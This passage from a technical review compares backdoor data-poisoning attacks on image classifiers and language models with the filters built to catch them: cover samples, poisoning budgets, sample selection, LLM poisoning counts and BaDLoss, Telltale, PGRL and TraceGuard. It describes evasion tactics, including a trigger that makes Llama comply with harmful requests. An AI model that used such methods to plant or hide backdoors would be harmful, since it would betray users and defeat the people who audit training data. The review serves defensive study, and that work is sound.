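Adding up to about 150 cover samples made the attack somewhat less successful without a defense but much more successful against the filter. Beyond that, SPECTRE already missed almost all the poison, and extra cover samples mostly weakened the attack. The differences in the last column between 300 and 450 cover samples are probably noise, because each figure averages only three runs.

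Neither part of the design was enough alone. Without the varied and stronger triggers, 150 cover samples reduced the attack's success rate to 52.1% with no defense, and SPECTRE reduced it further to 32.5%. Raising the number of falsely labelled images to 1,000 didn't solve the problem, because the trigger became a strong statistical pattern again, which made the attack noticeably easier to detect.

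Much of the evasion also depended on the network. Another outlier filter, Spectral Signature, removed 10% of the poisoned samples from the patch version of the attack on ResNet-20, but 53.3% on VGG-16. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on ResNet-20 and 63.6% on VGG-16.

Cover samples hid the poisoned training samples better than they hid the inputs used in the attack itself. STRIP removed only 21.3% of the patch-poisoned samples from the training set, compared with all of them for an ordinary patch attack. At test time, when the attacker used the stronger trigger, STRIP detected 99.9% of the patch inputs.

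Qi and colleagues designed cover samples to bring poison closer to clean data. Guo and colleagues found that cover samples also slow the learning of poison. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by loss after ten epochs and tested how well low loss identified poison from the blended cover-sample attack. The ranking did worse than chance at poisoning rates of both 0.3% and 5%, so poisoned images tended to have higher losses than clean ones. For a patch attack and a clean-label attack without cover samples, it did better than chance, though by a smaller margin at 0.3%.

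In their explanation, poisoned samples teach the model to associate the trigger with the target class, while cover samples, which also contain the trigger, teach the model to ignore it.

Adding cover samples can make a weak attack fail. When Guo and colleagues added them to a clean-label attack at a 5% poisoning rate, its success rate fell from 99% to 2%. The model could already fit the poisoned images' correct labels without the trigger, and the cover samples further trained it to ignore the trigger.

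### Why results for ABL conflict

ABL greatly weakened cover-sample attacks in tests by He and colleagues, although it should fail against them if cover samples make poison slow to learn. With randomly chosen images and a ResNet-18 model, ABL cut the success rate of the blended version from 76.5% to 4.5% and that of the patch version from 97.5% to 5.2%. Boundary selection raised the rates after ABL only to 6.9% and 8.7%. The blended version did better on VGG16, where its success rate after ABL was 25.4% with random images.

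Guo and colleagues report that ABL detected none of the blended attack's poisoned samples at either poisoning rate and failed to stop the attack. Qi and colleagues had already found no poisoned samples from either version among those that ABL isolated.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Poisoning rate | Network | Share of data ABL isolated | Result for cover-sample attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 0.2% | ResNet-18 | 1% | Attack success of 4.5% and 5.2% |
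| Qi and colleagues | 0.3%, plus cover samples | ResNet-20 | 1% | No poison among the isolated samples |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.3% and 5% | ResNet-18 with extra layers | 5% | No poison detected |

The poisoning rate can't explain the conflict. He and colleagues used the lowest rate, which should have made it harder for ABL to catch poisoned samples. Guo and colleagues isolated five times as large a share of the data, which should have made it easier to catch some of them, although they measured losses after 10 epochs instead of the original 20.

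Low poisoning rates partly explain ABL's failure in the other two tests. In the test by Qi and colleagues, ABL isolated 500 images, but even for an ordinary patch attack only 4.2% of them were poisoned, so it caught about 21 of the 150 poisoned images. Guo and colleagues found that ABL detected only 2% of ordinary patch poison at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, so its failure at that rate is little evidence about the effect of cover samples.

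At 5%, ABL detected 95% of the ordinary patch poison but none of the poison from the blended cover-sample attack. Of two related defences, PIPD, which starts from ABL's isolated samples, also found none, and ASD flagged 39% of the poison but 51% of the clean images.

The triggers in that comparison differ, so the cover samples may not be the only cause. Guo and colleagues separated the two effects in one experiment at 5% by keeping the patch trigger fixed. With cover samples, the poison kept much higher losses than clean data, and without them the model learned the backdoor. The experiment used part of their own defence, PGRL, instead of ordinary training.

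ABL may have lowered the attack success rate in the tests by He and colleagues without finding the poisoned images. If the isolated samples are clean, unlearning them may damage the model, and a damaged model may also respond less to the trigger. Clean accuracy after the defence and the number of poisoned images isolated would help test this explanation.

It is also unclear whether He and colleagues measured some of their baseline figures afresh. For the two cover-sample attacks with random images, they give the same success rates as Qi and colleagues, to the decimal, with no defence, against Spectral Signature and against Neural Cleanse. These six figures match even though the experiments used different networks and numbers of poisoned images.

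Their STRIP figures for the same attacks, 0.7% and 21.3%, match the earlier paper's figures for something else, the share of poisoned samples that STRIP removed. A filter that removes 0.7% of the poison would leave the attack almost as successful as before, so these two figures are not reliable evidence that STRIP stopped the attacks. The ABL success rates have no counterpart in the earlier paper, and the overlap in the STRIP figures doesn't show that the ABL rates are wrong.

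The evidence that ABL misses this poison is stronger, because two groups directly checked which samples it isolated. The low success rates that He and colleagues report may still be correct for their settings, but those rates don't show that cover-sample poison has low losses.

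## What a small poisoning budget changes

ABL caught nearly all of the ordinary patch poison at a 5% poisoning rate but almost none at 0.3%, so a small budget can help an attacker hide. Every extra poisoned sample also adds work and risk, because the attacker has to make it, place it in a public source and hope that it survives collection, as Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*.

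With too few poisoned samples, though, the backdoor doesn't work. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023), and the table shows how often each succeeded. They poisoned randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, trained a ResNet-34 and averaged three runs.

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Patch | Blended pattern | Stripes with correct labels (SIG) |
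|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.054% | 0.9% | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| 54 | 0.108% | 1.7% | 23.7% | 6.2% |
| 108 | 0.216% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 12.0% |
| 216 | 0.432% | 81.7% | 75.7% | 18.7% |
| 432 | 0.864% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 36.5% |

The patch attack's success rate rises from almost nothing to 63% when the number of poisoned images doubles from 54 to 108. Even a mediocre filter could stop an attack that uses 108 images, because removing a typical half of them would leave only 54. If the attack used 432, removing half would leave 216, enough for 82% success.

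A larger budget doesn't help if the trigger is too hard to learn. Alex and colleagues poisoned 4% of the GTSRB road sign images with a single altered pixel, and the attack succeeded only 1% of the time. The same poison succeeded more than 90% of the time when the dataset also contained their other attacks, so poison that fails when tested alone may still be harmful.

### How the poisoning rate affects learning speed

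*Backdoor Learning Curves* measures how readily a model takes up a backdoor by giving the poisoned samples a weight *β* in training. The model minimises

$$\text{clean loss} + \beta \cdot \text{poison loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity},$$

where *λ* sets how strongly training penalises a complex model. At *β* = 0 the poison has no effect, and at *β* = 1 it counts in full. The learning curve plots the loss on test inputs carrying the trigger against *β*. If that loss drops steeply near zero, the model adopts the backdoor even when the poison counts for very little.

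A higher poisoning rate, a larger or more visible trigger, and a more complex model each made the curves steeper. The experiments covered simple two-class classifiers at poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 20%, and pretrained networks fine-tuned on Imagenette at rates of 5% and 15%. The table gives the attack success rates for the networks.

| Network and training | 5% poisoned | 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
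| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 80.7% | 95.1% |

Network choice matters most at the lower poisoning rate, where the larger network is far more vulnerable. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network therefore can't be sure how many poisoned samples are enough. With a strong enough complexity penalty, some simple classifiers kept high accuracy on clean data while the backdoor failed. Fewer settings achieved this when the trigger was larger or more visible.

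"Speed" on these curves means how little weight the poison needs, not how few epochs it takes. The measure is also not very informative about deep networks. For ResNet-18 after ten epochs, the initial slope was 0.9955 at both poisoning rates, on a scale where 1 is the steepest possible drop, even though attack success more than doubled.

Alex and colleagues tracked the loss at each epoch, which is the signal a filter uses. They report that images poisoned with a blended random-noise trigger were harder to learn than clean CIFAR-10 images at low poisoning rates and easier at high ones. The trigger was the same throughout, so how hard this poison is to learn depends on how much of it is in the training data.

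A low-loss filter should therefore work better against a large budget, and a high-loss filter against a small one. At some poisoning rate in between, the poison's losses may look much like those of clean data. Alex and colleagues say this may be a weakness of BaDLoss, their defence based on whole loss trajectories, but they didn't test an attack that exploits it. An attacker would have to find that rate without knowing the victim's training settings, which also affect how quickly the samples are learned.

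### The arithmetic of rare poison

A small budget makes filtering expensive even if the filter ranks the data perfectly. Suppose 100 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the defender discards the 5% with the highest loss, or 2,500 images. If all the poison is among them, the filter has perfect recall, but it has also removed 2,400 clean images. Its precision, the share of discarded images that were poisoned, is

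$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{number poisoned}}{\text{number discarded}} = \frac{1 \times 100}{2{,}500} = 4\%.$$

The next table gives the best possible result at other budgets, with the defender always discarding 2,500 images.

| Poisoned images | Poisoned images removed | Poisoned images left | Clean images removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 100% |
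| 500 | 500 | 0 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 2,400 | 4% |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 2,475 | 1% |

An attack with 5,000 poisoned images uses more than the defender is willing to discard. The defender can discard all the poisoned images if there are 100 or fewer, but almost everything discarded is then clean.

The 4.8% of clean images that a high-loss filter discards are the hardest ones, including rare, correct examples that the model needs. Losing a random sample of the same size would do little harm. Checking the discarded images by hand would recover the useful examples, but a reviewer would have to look at 25 images for each poisoned one, and might not recognise a clean-label image as poisoned.

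A filter can stop an attack without perfect recall. If it caught 60 of the 100 poisoned images, the remaining 40 would probably be too few for the patch attack in the first table. But the defender can't know in advance how many poisoned images an unknown trigger needs to work.

Low precision is a bigger problem for a defence that unlearns the images it isolates. Zhu and colleagues ran ABL against attacks with 108 poisoned images. It cut the patch attack's success from 69.7% to 18.9% and the blended attack's from 53.2% to 30.1%, but clean accuracy fell from about 94% to 62.4% and 71.8%, respectively. If ABL isolated its usual 1% of the data, or 500 images, at least 392 of the images it unlearned were clean. Unlearning clean images could also explain why cover-sample attacks at a 0.2% poisoning rate had low success rates against ABL.

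### Why some poisoned samples count for more

An attacker who can poison only a few samples can try to make each one more effective. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the most effective samples by counting forgetting events. They added one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones in CIFAR-10 and trained a VGG-16 network. Of the poisoned samples, 66.1% had no forgetting events, 17.0% had one and 16.9% had at least two.

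The researchers then removed poisoned samples and retrained the model. Removing them at random weakened the attack from the start. When they began with the samples that the model forgot least, removing the first 40% barely changed the attack's success rate. The rate began to fall between 40% and 60%, although the model had never forgotten any of the samples removed up to that point. It fell quickly beyond 60%, where the forgettable samples start.

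A filter that finds the easiest poison first could remove 40% of the poison with almost no benefit if low-loss samples are mostly those the model never forgets. But forgetting and loss are different measures, and Xia and colleagues didn't run a loss-based filter.

When the researchers added more poison, the number of never-forgotten samples grew, while the number forgotten more than once stayed about the same. They suggest that the trigger is so easy to learn that extra copies only make it easier. This fits Alex and colleagues' finding that poison becomes easier to learn as the poisoning rate rises.

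Xia and colleagues used forgetting events to search for better images to poison. On CIFAR-10, the chosen images matched the success rate of random ones with only 47% to 75% as many poisoned samples. The comparison favored random selection, since it used the best of 30 random runs but the best of only three runs with selection. The chosen images also worked better than random ones when the victim used a different network or different training settings.

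*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that selecting which samples to poison raised attack success from 87.1% to 92.3% with one poisoned image per 100 clean ones. It also extended the approach to text, audio and estimating age from faces.

Zhu and colleagues found that using forgetting events helped much less at smaller budgets. With 108 poisoned images, the method raised the patch attack's success from 62.6% to 64.7% and the blended attack's from 50.7% to 51.1%, both well within the variation between runs. They replaced the original images with poisoned versions, whereas Xia and colleagues added the poisoned versions to the full clean dataset.

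Zhu and colleagues' own method looks for poisoned samples on which a surrogate model has a high loss, and it reached 76.4% and 64.6%. With 27 images, it made no clear difference to either attack. They conclude that so few samples with a fixed trigger don't contain enough information to plant a backdoor, whichever images the attacker picks. The clean-label SIG attack did improve, but only from 3.5% to 11.4%.

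The poison that worked best in their tests had few forgetting events, which seems to contradict the earlier result. This may partly be because "hard" means different things in the two cases. Their method compares the loss on the poisoned image under its false label with the loss on the original image under its true label. The gap is largest for images that the model recognises easily. An obvious horse labelled "dog" is hard to learn because only the trigger can explain the label.

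Li and colleagues' findings also support this. Their most useful samples tended to come from low-curvature regions of the loss surface, which earlier work had linked to images without conflicting features. They also found that a sample's usefulness depends on how the image and the trigger interact, so no image is a good choice for every trigger. The low-curvature finding would also explain why confidence-driven sampling, which picks images near the decision boundary, slightly weakened false-label attacks when there was no defence.

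### Attackers who control one class

With correct labels the logic runs the other way, and the attack benefits from images whose content is hard to recognise.

*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an attacker who supplies the images for one class and sees nothing else. For example, a dataset of plant species might get each species' images from a different region, and one supplier could be malicious. This attacker can't train a surrogate model on the full dataset to find which images are hard to learn.

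Nguyen and colleagues instead estimated difficulty with a publicly available pretrained network. They treated an image as hard if the network's representation of it was far from those of similar images in the class. The estimate was rough (its correlation with a standard difficulty measure that requires the whole dataset was 0.50), but it still made a large difference. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 when the attacker supplies all 5,000 images of one class.

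| Attack | 250 random images | 250 hard images | 1,000 random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 30.8% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Blended pattern | 28.9% | 47.7% | 44.3% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 50.3% | 81.7% | 78.5% |

For all three attacks, 250 hard images were more effective than 1,000 random ones, but on a VGG19 network this was true only of the patch attack. The gains were also smaller on road signs, where the patch attack never succeeded more than 22% of the time.

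Hard images also helped Narcissus, an attack that uses a trigger optimised in advance. With 25 poisoned images, it succeeded 13.1% of the time when those images were easy, 56.2% when they were chosen at random and 89.7% when they were hard. A defence test that poisons random images could therefore badly underestimate how often an attack with 25 poisoned images can succeed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the striped attack against STRIP and a pruning defence, but not against a loss-based filter. Their 250 poisoned images make up 5% of the target class, so a filter that discards the highest-loss 5% of each class would discard just enough images to remove them all. But it would have to run before the model learns the trigger, and each unusual clean image it discarded from that class would leave a poisoned one in the data.

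### When forgetting events are too rare

Forgetting events help rank samples only if training lasts long enough for the model to forget some of them. Lee and colleagues studied models for computer code, which developers usually pretrain and then fine-tune for only three to five epochs, compared with 60 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. As triggers, they used harmless code changes, such as a statement that never runs or a renamed function.

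Across five types of trigger, the model forgot at most 4.8% of the poisoned samples twice, and none more than twice. When the trigger was a renamed function, it never forgot 96.4% of the samples. Nearly every sample therefore had a count of zero or one, so the counts could hardly be used to rank them. A defender who filtered by forgetting events would face the same problem.

One task was to detect security flaws in code. The attacker wanted the model to label flawed code as safe, and poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or 21 programs. The unpoisoned model already missed many flaws, so the first column of the table is the baseline for the others.

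| Trigger | No poison | Random selection | Forgetting events | Trigger's effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that never runs | 56.7% | 60.6% | 67.4% | 70.7% |
| Varied statements that never run | 55.8% | 58.3% | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 92.8% |

The last column shows the method Lee and colleagues propose. It scores a program by how much a model's support for the attacker's answer changes when the trigger is masked or replaced with something harmless. This separates the trigger's effect from the program's difficulty.

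Forgetting events still beat random selection for two of these triggers, which is surprising for such a coarse score. Lee and colleagues argue that the search becomes close to random when nearly all the counts are equal. Some of the gap may be chance, since there were only three runs for each selection method and five for random selection. Results varied widely at the smallest budgets. On a code-repair task, random selection at a 0.2% rate succeeded 57.8% of the time with one trigger, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

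Better selection lets an attacker use fewer samples. The paper notes that it may also make each sample easier or harder to detect, but the experiments didn't include any defences, so they don't show which.

### How many documents a language model needs

Souly and colleagues found that whether a backdoor works depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Larger language models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if a backdoor needed a fixed share of it. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and planted a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish.

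With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested, but with 100 it failed. The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 indicated noticeably degraded text, and all the successful attacks ended with a rise above 200. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents, although the largest models had by then read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

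When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the amount of clean data.

The model needed more poisoned samples in total when many of them were packed into the same training batches, possibly because it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

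Because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, a filter that discards a fixed share of the training data removes more clean data for each poisoned document as models and their training sets grow. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If a defender discarded 1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, at most 0.016% of the 2.6 billion discarded tokens could be poisoned.

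Souly and colleagues didn't vary the difficulty of the poison, so their experiments don't show whether harder or easier documents would change the number needed. They also didn't test a filter. In the main experiment, every poisoned document ended in random tokens, which no model can predict. The loss on that part should stay high even after the model has learned the backdoor, so a high-loss filter might find these documents easily. Poison that teaches a model to switch to German, or to answer a harmful question, consists of ordinary text and wouldn't have this weakness.

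### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on the lists still never answered Michael's questions in German.

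When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Longer training on the poison alone had no effect, and 20 times as much poison without the ordinary lists produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

Their explanation is that the poison alone doesn't show the model which feature matters. In a simplified version, the strength of the German habit is

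$$a \cdot \text{task} + b \cdot \text{trigger},$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every poisoned example has both the number task and the name Michael, so the data fix only the sum, *a* + *b* = 1. Clarke and colleagues argue that training then favours the task, and the habit doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. A clean example has the task without the name and without the habit, so *a* must be 0 and *b* must be 1.

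The clean examples here lack the trigger, and they worked best when they closely matched the poison in task and format. Unrelated instruction data didn't produce the effect. Cover samples, which carry the trigger, have the opposite effect from the clean examples.

The attacker still needs enough poisoned examples. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, on outdated bird names to make it talk as if it lived in the 19th century. After training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, it did so in 77.3% of its answers to Michael, compared with 7.7% when a training set of the same size had only 100 poisoned examples. Clean data isn't always necessary, since the same model learned the German habit from 100,000 poisoned lists alone in at least one run.

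A poisoned batch can do less harm when a model trains on it alone than when it is mixed with clean data, so a defender who tests a suspicious batch by itself could wrongly conclude that it is safe. The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch made the classifier mistake only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

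They don't report how quickly the models learned the poison, but the digit experiment suggests that clean data may make the poison harder to learn as well as making the backdoor stronger. Without the clean digits, nothing in the data contradicts the rule that a 0 or a 3 is a "7", so the poison should be easy to fit. With the clean digits, the shape of each poisoned digit points to a label other than "7", so its loss should stay high until the classifier learns to use the patch.

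## Defences that use whole loss trajectories or other evidence

A filter that measures loss only once must do so at the right epoch, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which epoch that is. BaDLoss avoids this choice by comparing each example's whole loss trajectory with those of examples known to be clean. Alex and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as their unfavourable re-test of ABL.

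### BaDLoss

The defender takes five steps:

1. Include 250 trusted clean examples in the training set.
2. Train a model for 30% of the usual number of epochs (30 of 100 on CIFAR-10) and record the loss of every example at each epoch.
3. For each untrusted example, find the 50 trusted examples with the most similar trajectories and compute a score from its distances to them.
4. Remove the 40% of examples with the highest scores.
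5. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

If *s* with the subscript *i* is the list of losses for example *i*, its score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{g} \ln\left(\lVert s_i - s_g \rVert + \varepsilon\right),$$

where *g* runs over the 50 nearest trusted examples, the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance, and *ε* is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite.

The distance squares each difference in loss, so a loss below the trusted one counts as much as a loss equally far above it. The invented numbers below illustrate this with three epochs and one trusted example.

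| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 | Distance from the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | – |
| Ordinary clean | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Poison learned fast | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.58 |
| Poison learned slowly | 2.60 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 2.04 |
| Poison with a slow start | 2.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Hard clean | 2.40 | 1.90 | 1.20 | 1.51 |

The slow-starting poison behaves roughly like Narcissus. At epoch 5 its loss is the same as the trusted example's, so a filter that used only the loss at that epoch would miss it.

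The hard clean example is farther from the trusted examples than that poison is, so BaDLoss would remove it first. The score uses only the nearest 50 of the 250 trusted examples, so the hard clean example would get a low score only if about a fifth of the trusted set were as hard as it is.

### Results and costs of BaDLoss

Alex and colleagues argue that several attackers may poison data from the open web, so they put all their attacks into one dataset. On CIFAR-10, with seven attacks and about 8% of the images poisoned, BaDLoss lowered average attack success from 81.12% to 7.98%. Eight other defences left average success at 63.44%. With BaDLoss, average success was 10.29% on road signs and 19.17% on Imagenette. On ImageNet, where five attacks together poisoned only 0.28% of the images, BaDLoss lowered it from 88.57% to 15.61%.

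The method also stopped poison that low-loss filters tend to miss. When Alex and colleagues tested each attack alone on CIFAR-10, the single-pixel attack's success rate fell from 67.12% to 0.92%, and Narcissus's from 75.60% to 0.72%. The method was less effective against the striped SIG attack, which still succeeded 33.52% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 46.00% on ImageNet when the other attacks were present.

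Much depends on removing as much as 40% of the data, as a test of different cut-offs on CIFAR-10 shows.

| Share of data removed | Average attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 91.76% |
| 10% | 82.24% | 91.33% |
| 20% | 60.24% | 90.95% |
| 30% | 33.25% | 89.88% |
| 40% | 11.35% | 88.43% |
| 50% | 6.39% | 85.75% |

(The 11.35% and the 7.98% above are for the same setting. Nearly all of the difference comes from one blended attack, whose success rate is 29.69% in one set of results and 6.16% in the other.)

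Removing 10% of the data could have eliminated all the poison, but it had no effect on average attack success. Many poisoned images must therefore have had lower scores than thousands of clean ones. The comparison with other defences is also uneven, because three of them removed only 15% of the data. With one of these, Spectral Signatures, average attack success was 46.36%, which is lower than with BaDLoss at a 20% cut. Alex and colleagues didn't test the other defences at 40%.

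The 40% cut was chosen by measuring attack success on CIFAR-10, then kept for the other datasets. A real defender can't measure the success of an unknown attack, so they can only choose a cut by deciding how much accuracy to give up.

On ImageNet the cut lowered accuracy from 57.99% to 54.49%. On the road signs it lowered overall accuracy only from 97.09% to 94.75%, but the harm was uneven across classes. BaDLoss rejected 25.5% of the clean images in the most common tenth of classes, which average 1,298 images each, and 52.5% in the rarest tenth, which average 140. That would leave a typical class in the rarest tenth with fewer than 70 images.

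Alex and colleagues suggest including a fixed number of trusted examples from every class, but didn't test this. With 43 classes, 250 trusted examples average fewer than six per class, and choosing them at random would give the rare classes even fewer.

BaDLoss cannot recognise poison whose loss trajectory matches that of clean data. Alex and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that producing such poison would take several rounds of training and too many resources to be practical. They didn't test such an attack.

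The argument about compute is more convincing for large models than for the small image classifiers in most of their experiments. A stronger reason to doubt the attack is that poison tuned on one model may behave differently on another, as probably happened in the tests of ASD and CBD. An experiment is still needed to test whether the attack works.

### Telltale

BaDLoss examines the first 30% of training, whereas Telltale examines the end. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found that the trajectories of clean and poisoned examples overlap heavily, but become easier to tell apart once the model has stopped improving. Telltale therefore discards the losses from before that point. A small neural network compresses what remains, and a Fourier transform then rewrites the result as a sum of waves of different frequencies:

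$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} z_n e^{-2\pi i k n/N},$$

where *z* is the compressed sequence, *N* is its length, and *X* with the subscript *k* gives the size and timing of the wave with frequency *k*.

The transform can distinguish loss sequences that have the same average. For example, the losses 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and the losses 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 both average 0.2. The transform gives both the same constant part, 0.8, but only the second sequence has a fast wave, of size 0.4. Telltale applies the compression before the transform, so its frequencies don't correspond exactly to ups and downs between epochs.

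Finally, the clustering method DBSCAN groups examples that lie close together. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, so it can keep a clean dataset in a single group. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Telltale, which needs no trusted data, flagged 1.24% of the images, while ASSET, an earlier filter that does need it, flagged about 37%.

It is less clear how much the Fourier transform contributes. The transform alone keeps all distances between sequences in proportion, so it can't make groups easier to separate by distance, but Telltale changes the distances by using the size and timing of each wave as separate coordinates. Without the transform, detection fell to 83.30% of the poison and false alarms rose to 40.10% of the clean images. But leaving out the transform also changes the scale of the data, and the clustering uses a fixed radius. If the researchers didn't adjust the radius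 for that test, the mismatch may explain part of the drop in performance.

The full method detected 99.90% of ordinary patch poison on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean images. On another network, it detected between 98.30% and 99.45% of the patch poison at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%. It also worked on sound recordings, text and estimating age from faces. Against Narcissus, it caught 24 of the 25 poisoned images but wrongly flagged 0.61% of clean images, or about 300, so more than nine in ten flagged images were clean.

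These results are counts of detected images. Gao, Peng and colleagues don't report how often the attacks succeed after a model is retrained on the filtered data.

Telltale can catch poison that the model learns late, as long as the model has learned it by the end of training, but poison that the model never learns is harder to find. Telltale missed 67 images poisoned with WaNet, and the trained model didn't give 40 of them the attacker's label. Gao, Peng and colleagues treat such images as having no backdoor effect. That is true of the model they trained, but a different model trained on the same data might learn them.

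Telltale's adaptive test used the published cover-sample attack, with 0.3% of the data poisoned. Telltale detected 95.33% of the poison and wrongly flagged 1.97% of the clean images. This is good evidence that it works against one kind of slow-to-learn poison. However, the attack's designers built it to defeat filters that look for separate clusters in a model's internal representations, and nobody adjusted it to hide from Telltale.

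### PGRL

PGRL, from Guo and colleagues, uses two checks that fail on different kinds of poison. The defender needs ten trusted images per class. A model trains on these alone for five epochs, then begins training on the full dataset.

The first check is whether each image resembles the class on its label. The method averages the model's representations of the trusted images in each class and gives every training image the label of the nearest average. The model trains on the image only if this provisional label matches the recorded one. An extra step stops the method from giving nearly all the images the same provisional label. Without that step, accuracy fell to 16% and the patch attack succeeded 99% of the time.

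The second check measures how close each image is to the trusted images of its recorded class. If *q* is the closeness, the image gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q > \tau \\ 2\,\dfrac{q - q_{\min}}{\tau - q_{\min}} - 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Guo and colleagues set the threshold *τ* so that 90% of the images get full weight. Below *τ*, the weight falls steadily from 1, reaching −1 for the most distant image. A negative weight makes the model unlearn the image until the model no longer gives the recorded label.

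The table gives the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each check found, first at a 5% poisoning rate and then at 0.3%.

| Attack | Label check alone | Distance check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1%, 5% | 98%, 99% | 99%, 100% |
| Blended pattern with cover samples | 98%, 95% | 99%, 7% | 96%, 86% |
| Clean-label frequency pattern | 0%, 0% | 91%, 97% | 93%, 93% |

The model learns patch poison quickly, so it soon gives a horse with the patch the provisional label "dog". This matches the image's false label, and the label check accepts it. Cover samples delay that learning, so the model keeps recognising the horse and the check detects the mismatch. Hard-to-learn poison is therefore easier to detect with the label check, even at the low rate where the distance check finds almost nothing.

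With both checks, attack success stayed below 2% and accuracy above 91% in all six tests. On ImageNet, PGRL reduced a patch attack's success from 97% to 1% and accuracy from 67% to 66%. With only one trusted image per class, it still stopped the patch attack on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell to 87%.

Neither check is suited to correctly labelled poison that looks ordinary to the model. Guo and colleagues built such an attack, giving the attacker full knowledge of PGRL, the training data and the architecture. With 5% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 66% of the time against PGRL.

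However, the same trigger worked 64% of the time when PGRL trained on unpoisoned data. It mostly fooled the model directly, so no filter on the training set could have stopped it. The test therefore doesn't show whether poison that changes the model can get past both checks.

### TraceGuard

All three methods rely on poison being unusual in some way, but an attacker may be able to make it look ordinary. *TraceGuard*, a September 2026 paper about datasets of images paired with text, considers what an attacker can't hide without weakening the attack. A few poisoned examples can change a model trained on far more clean data only if their effects reinforce each other, so they tend to have something in common, such as a repeated phrase, or pictures of one thing paired with text about another.

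TraceGuard looks for such patterns with pretrained networks that turn each image and text into a vector. It needs no trusted examples. It also never trains the model it protects, so it doesn't matter how quickly that model would learn the poison.

One of its six measurements takes the ten images most similar to a given image and compares their texts with the given text:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j} t_i \cdot t_j,$$

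where *t* stands for a text vector, *j* runs over the ten neighbours, and the dot product is high for similar texts. If a picture of a dog has a caption about a cat, its neighbours' captions will mostly be about dogs, and the score will be low. Other measurements count repeated phrases or test whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit the image better.

The method combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in the top 10%. It then has to decide how much to remove. For each candidate share *p*, it calculates *c*, the average count among the selected examples minus the average among the others, and picks the share with the largest value of

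$$p\,(c - 2).$$

Suppose *c* is 3.5 for the top 5% of examples, 2.9 for the top 10% and 2.3 for the top 20%. The values are 0.075, 0.09 and 0.06, so TraceGuard starts with the top 10%, which has the highest value. It then revises this selection by looking for uncommon phrases that many of the suspect examples share, or for a sharp drop in one of the measurements.

Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. VDC, the filter with the next-highest recall, removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. For models trained on the data TraceGuard kept, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 settings and at most 10% in 17.

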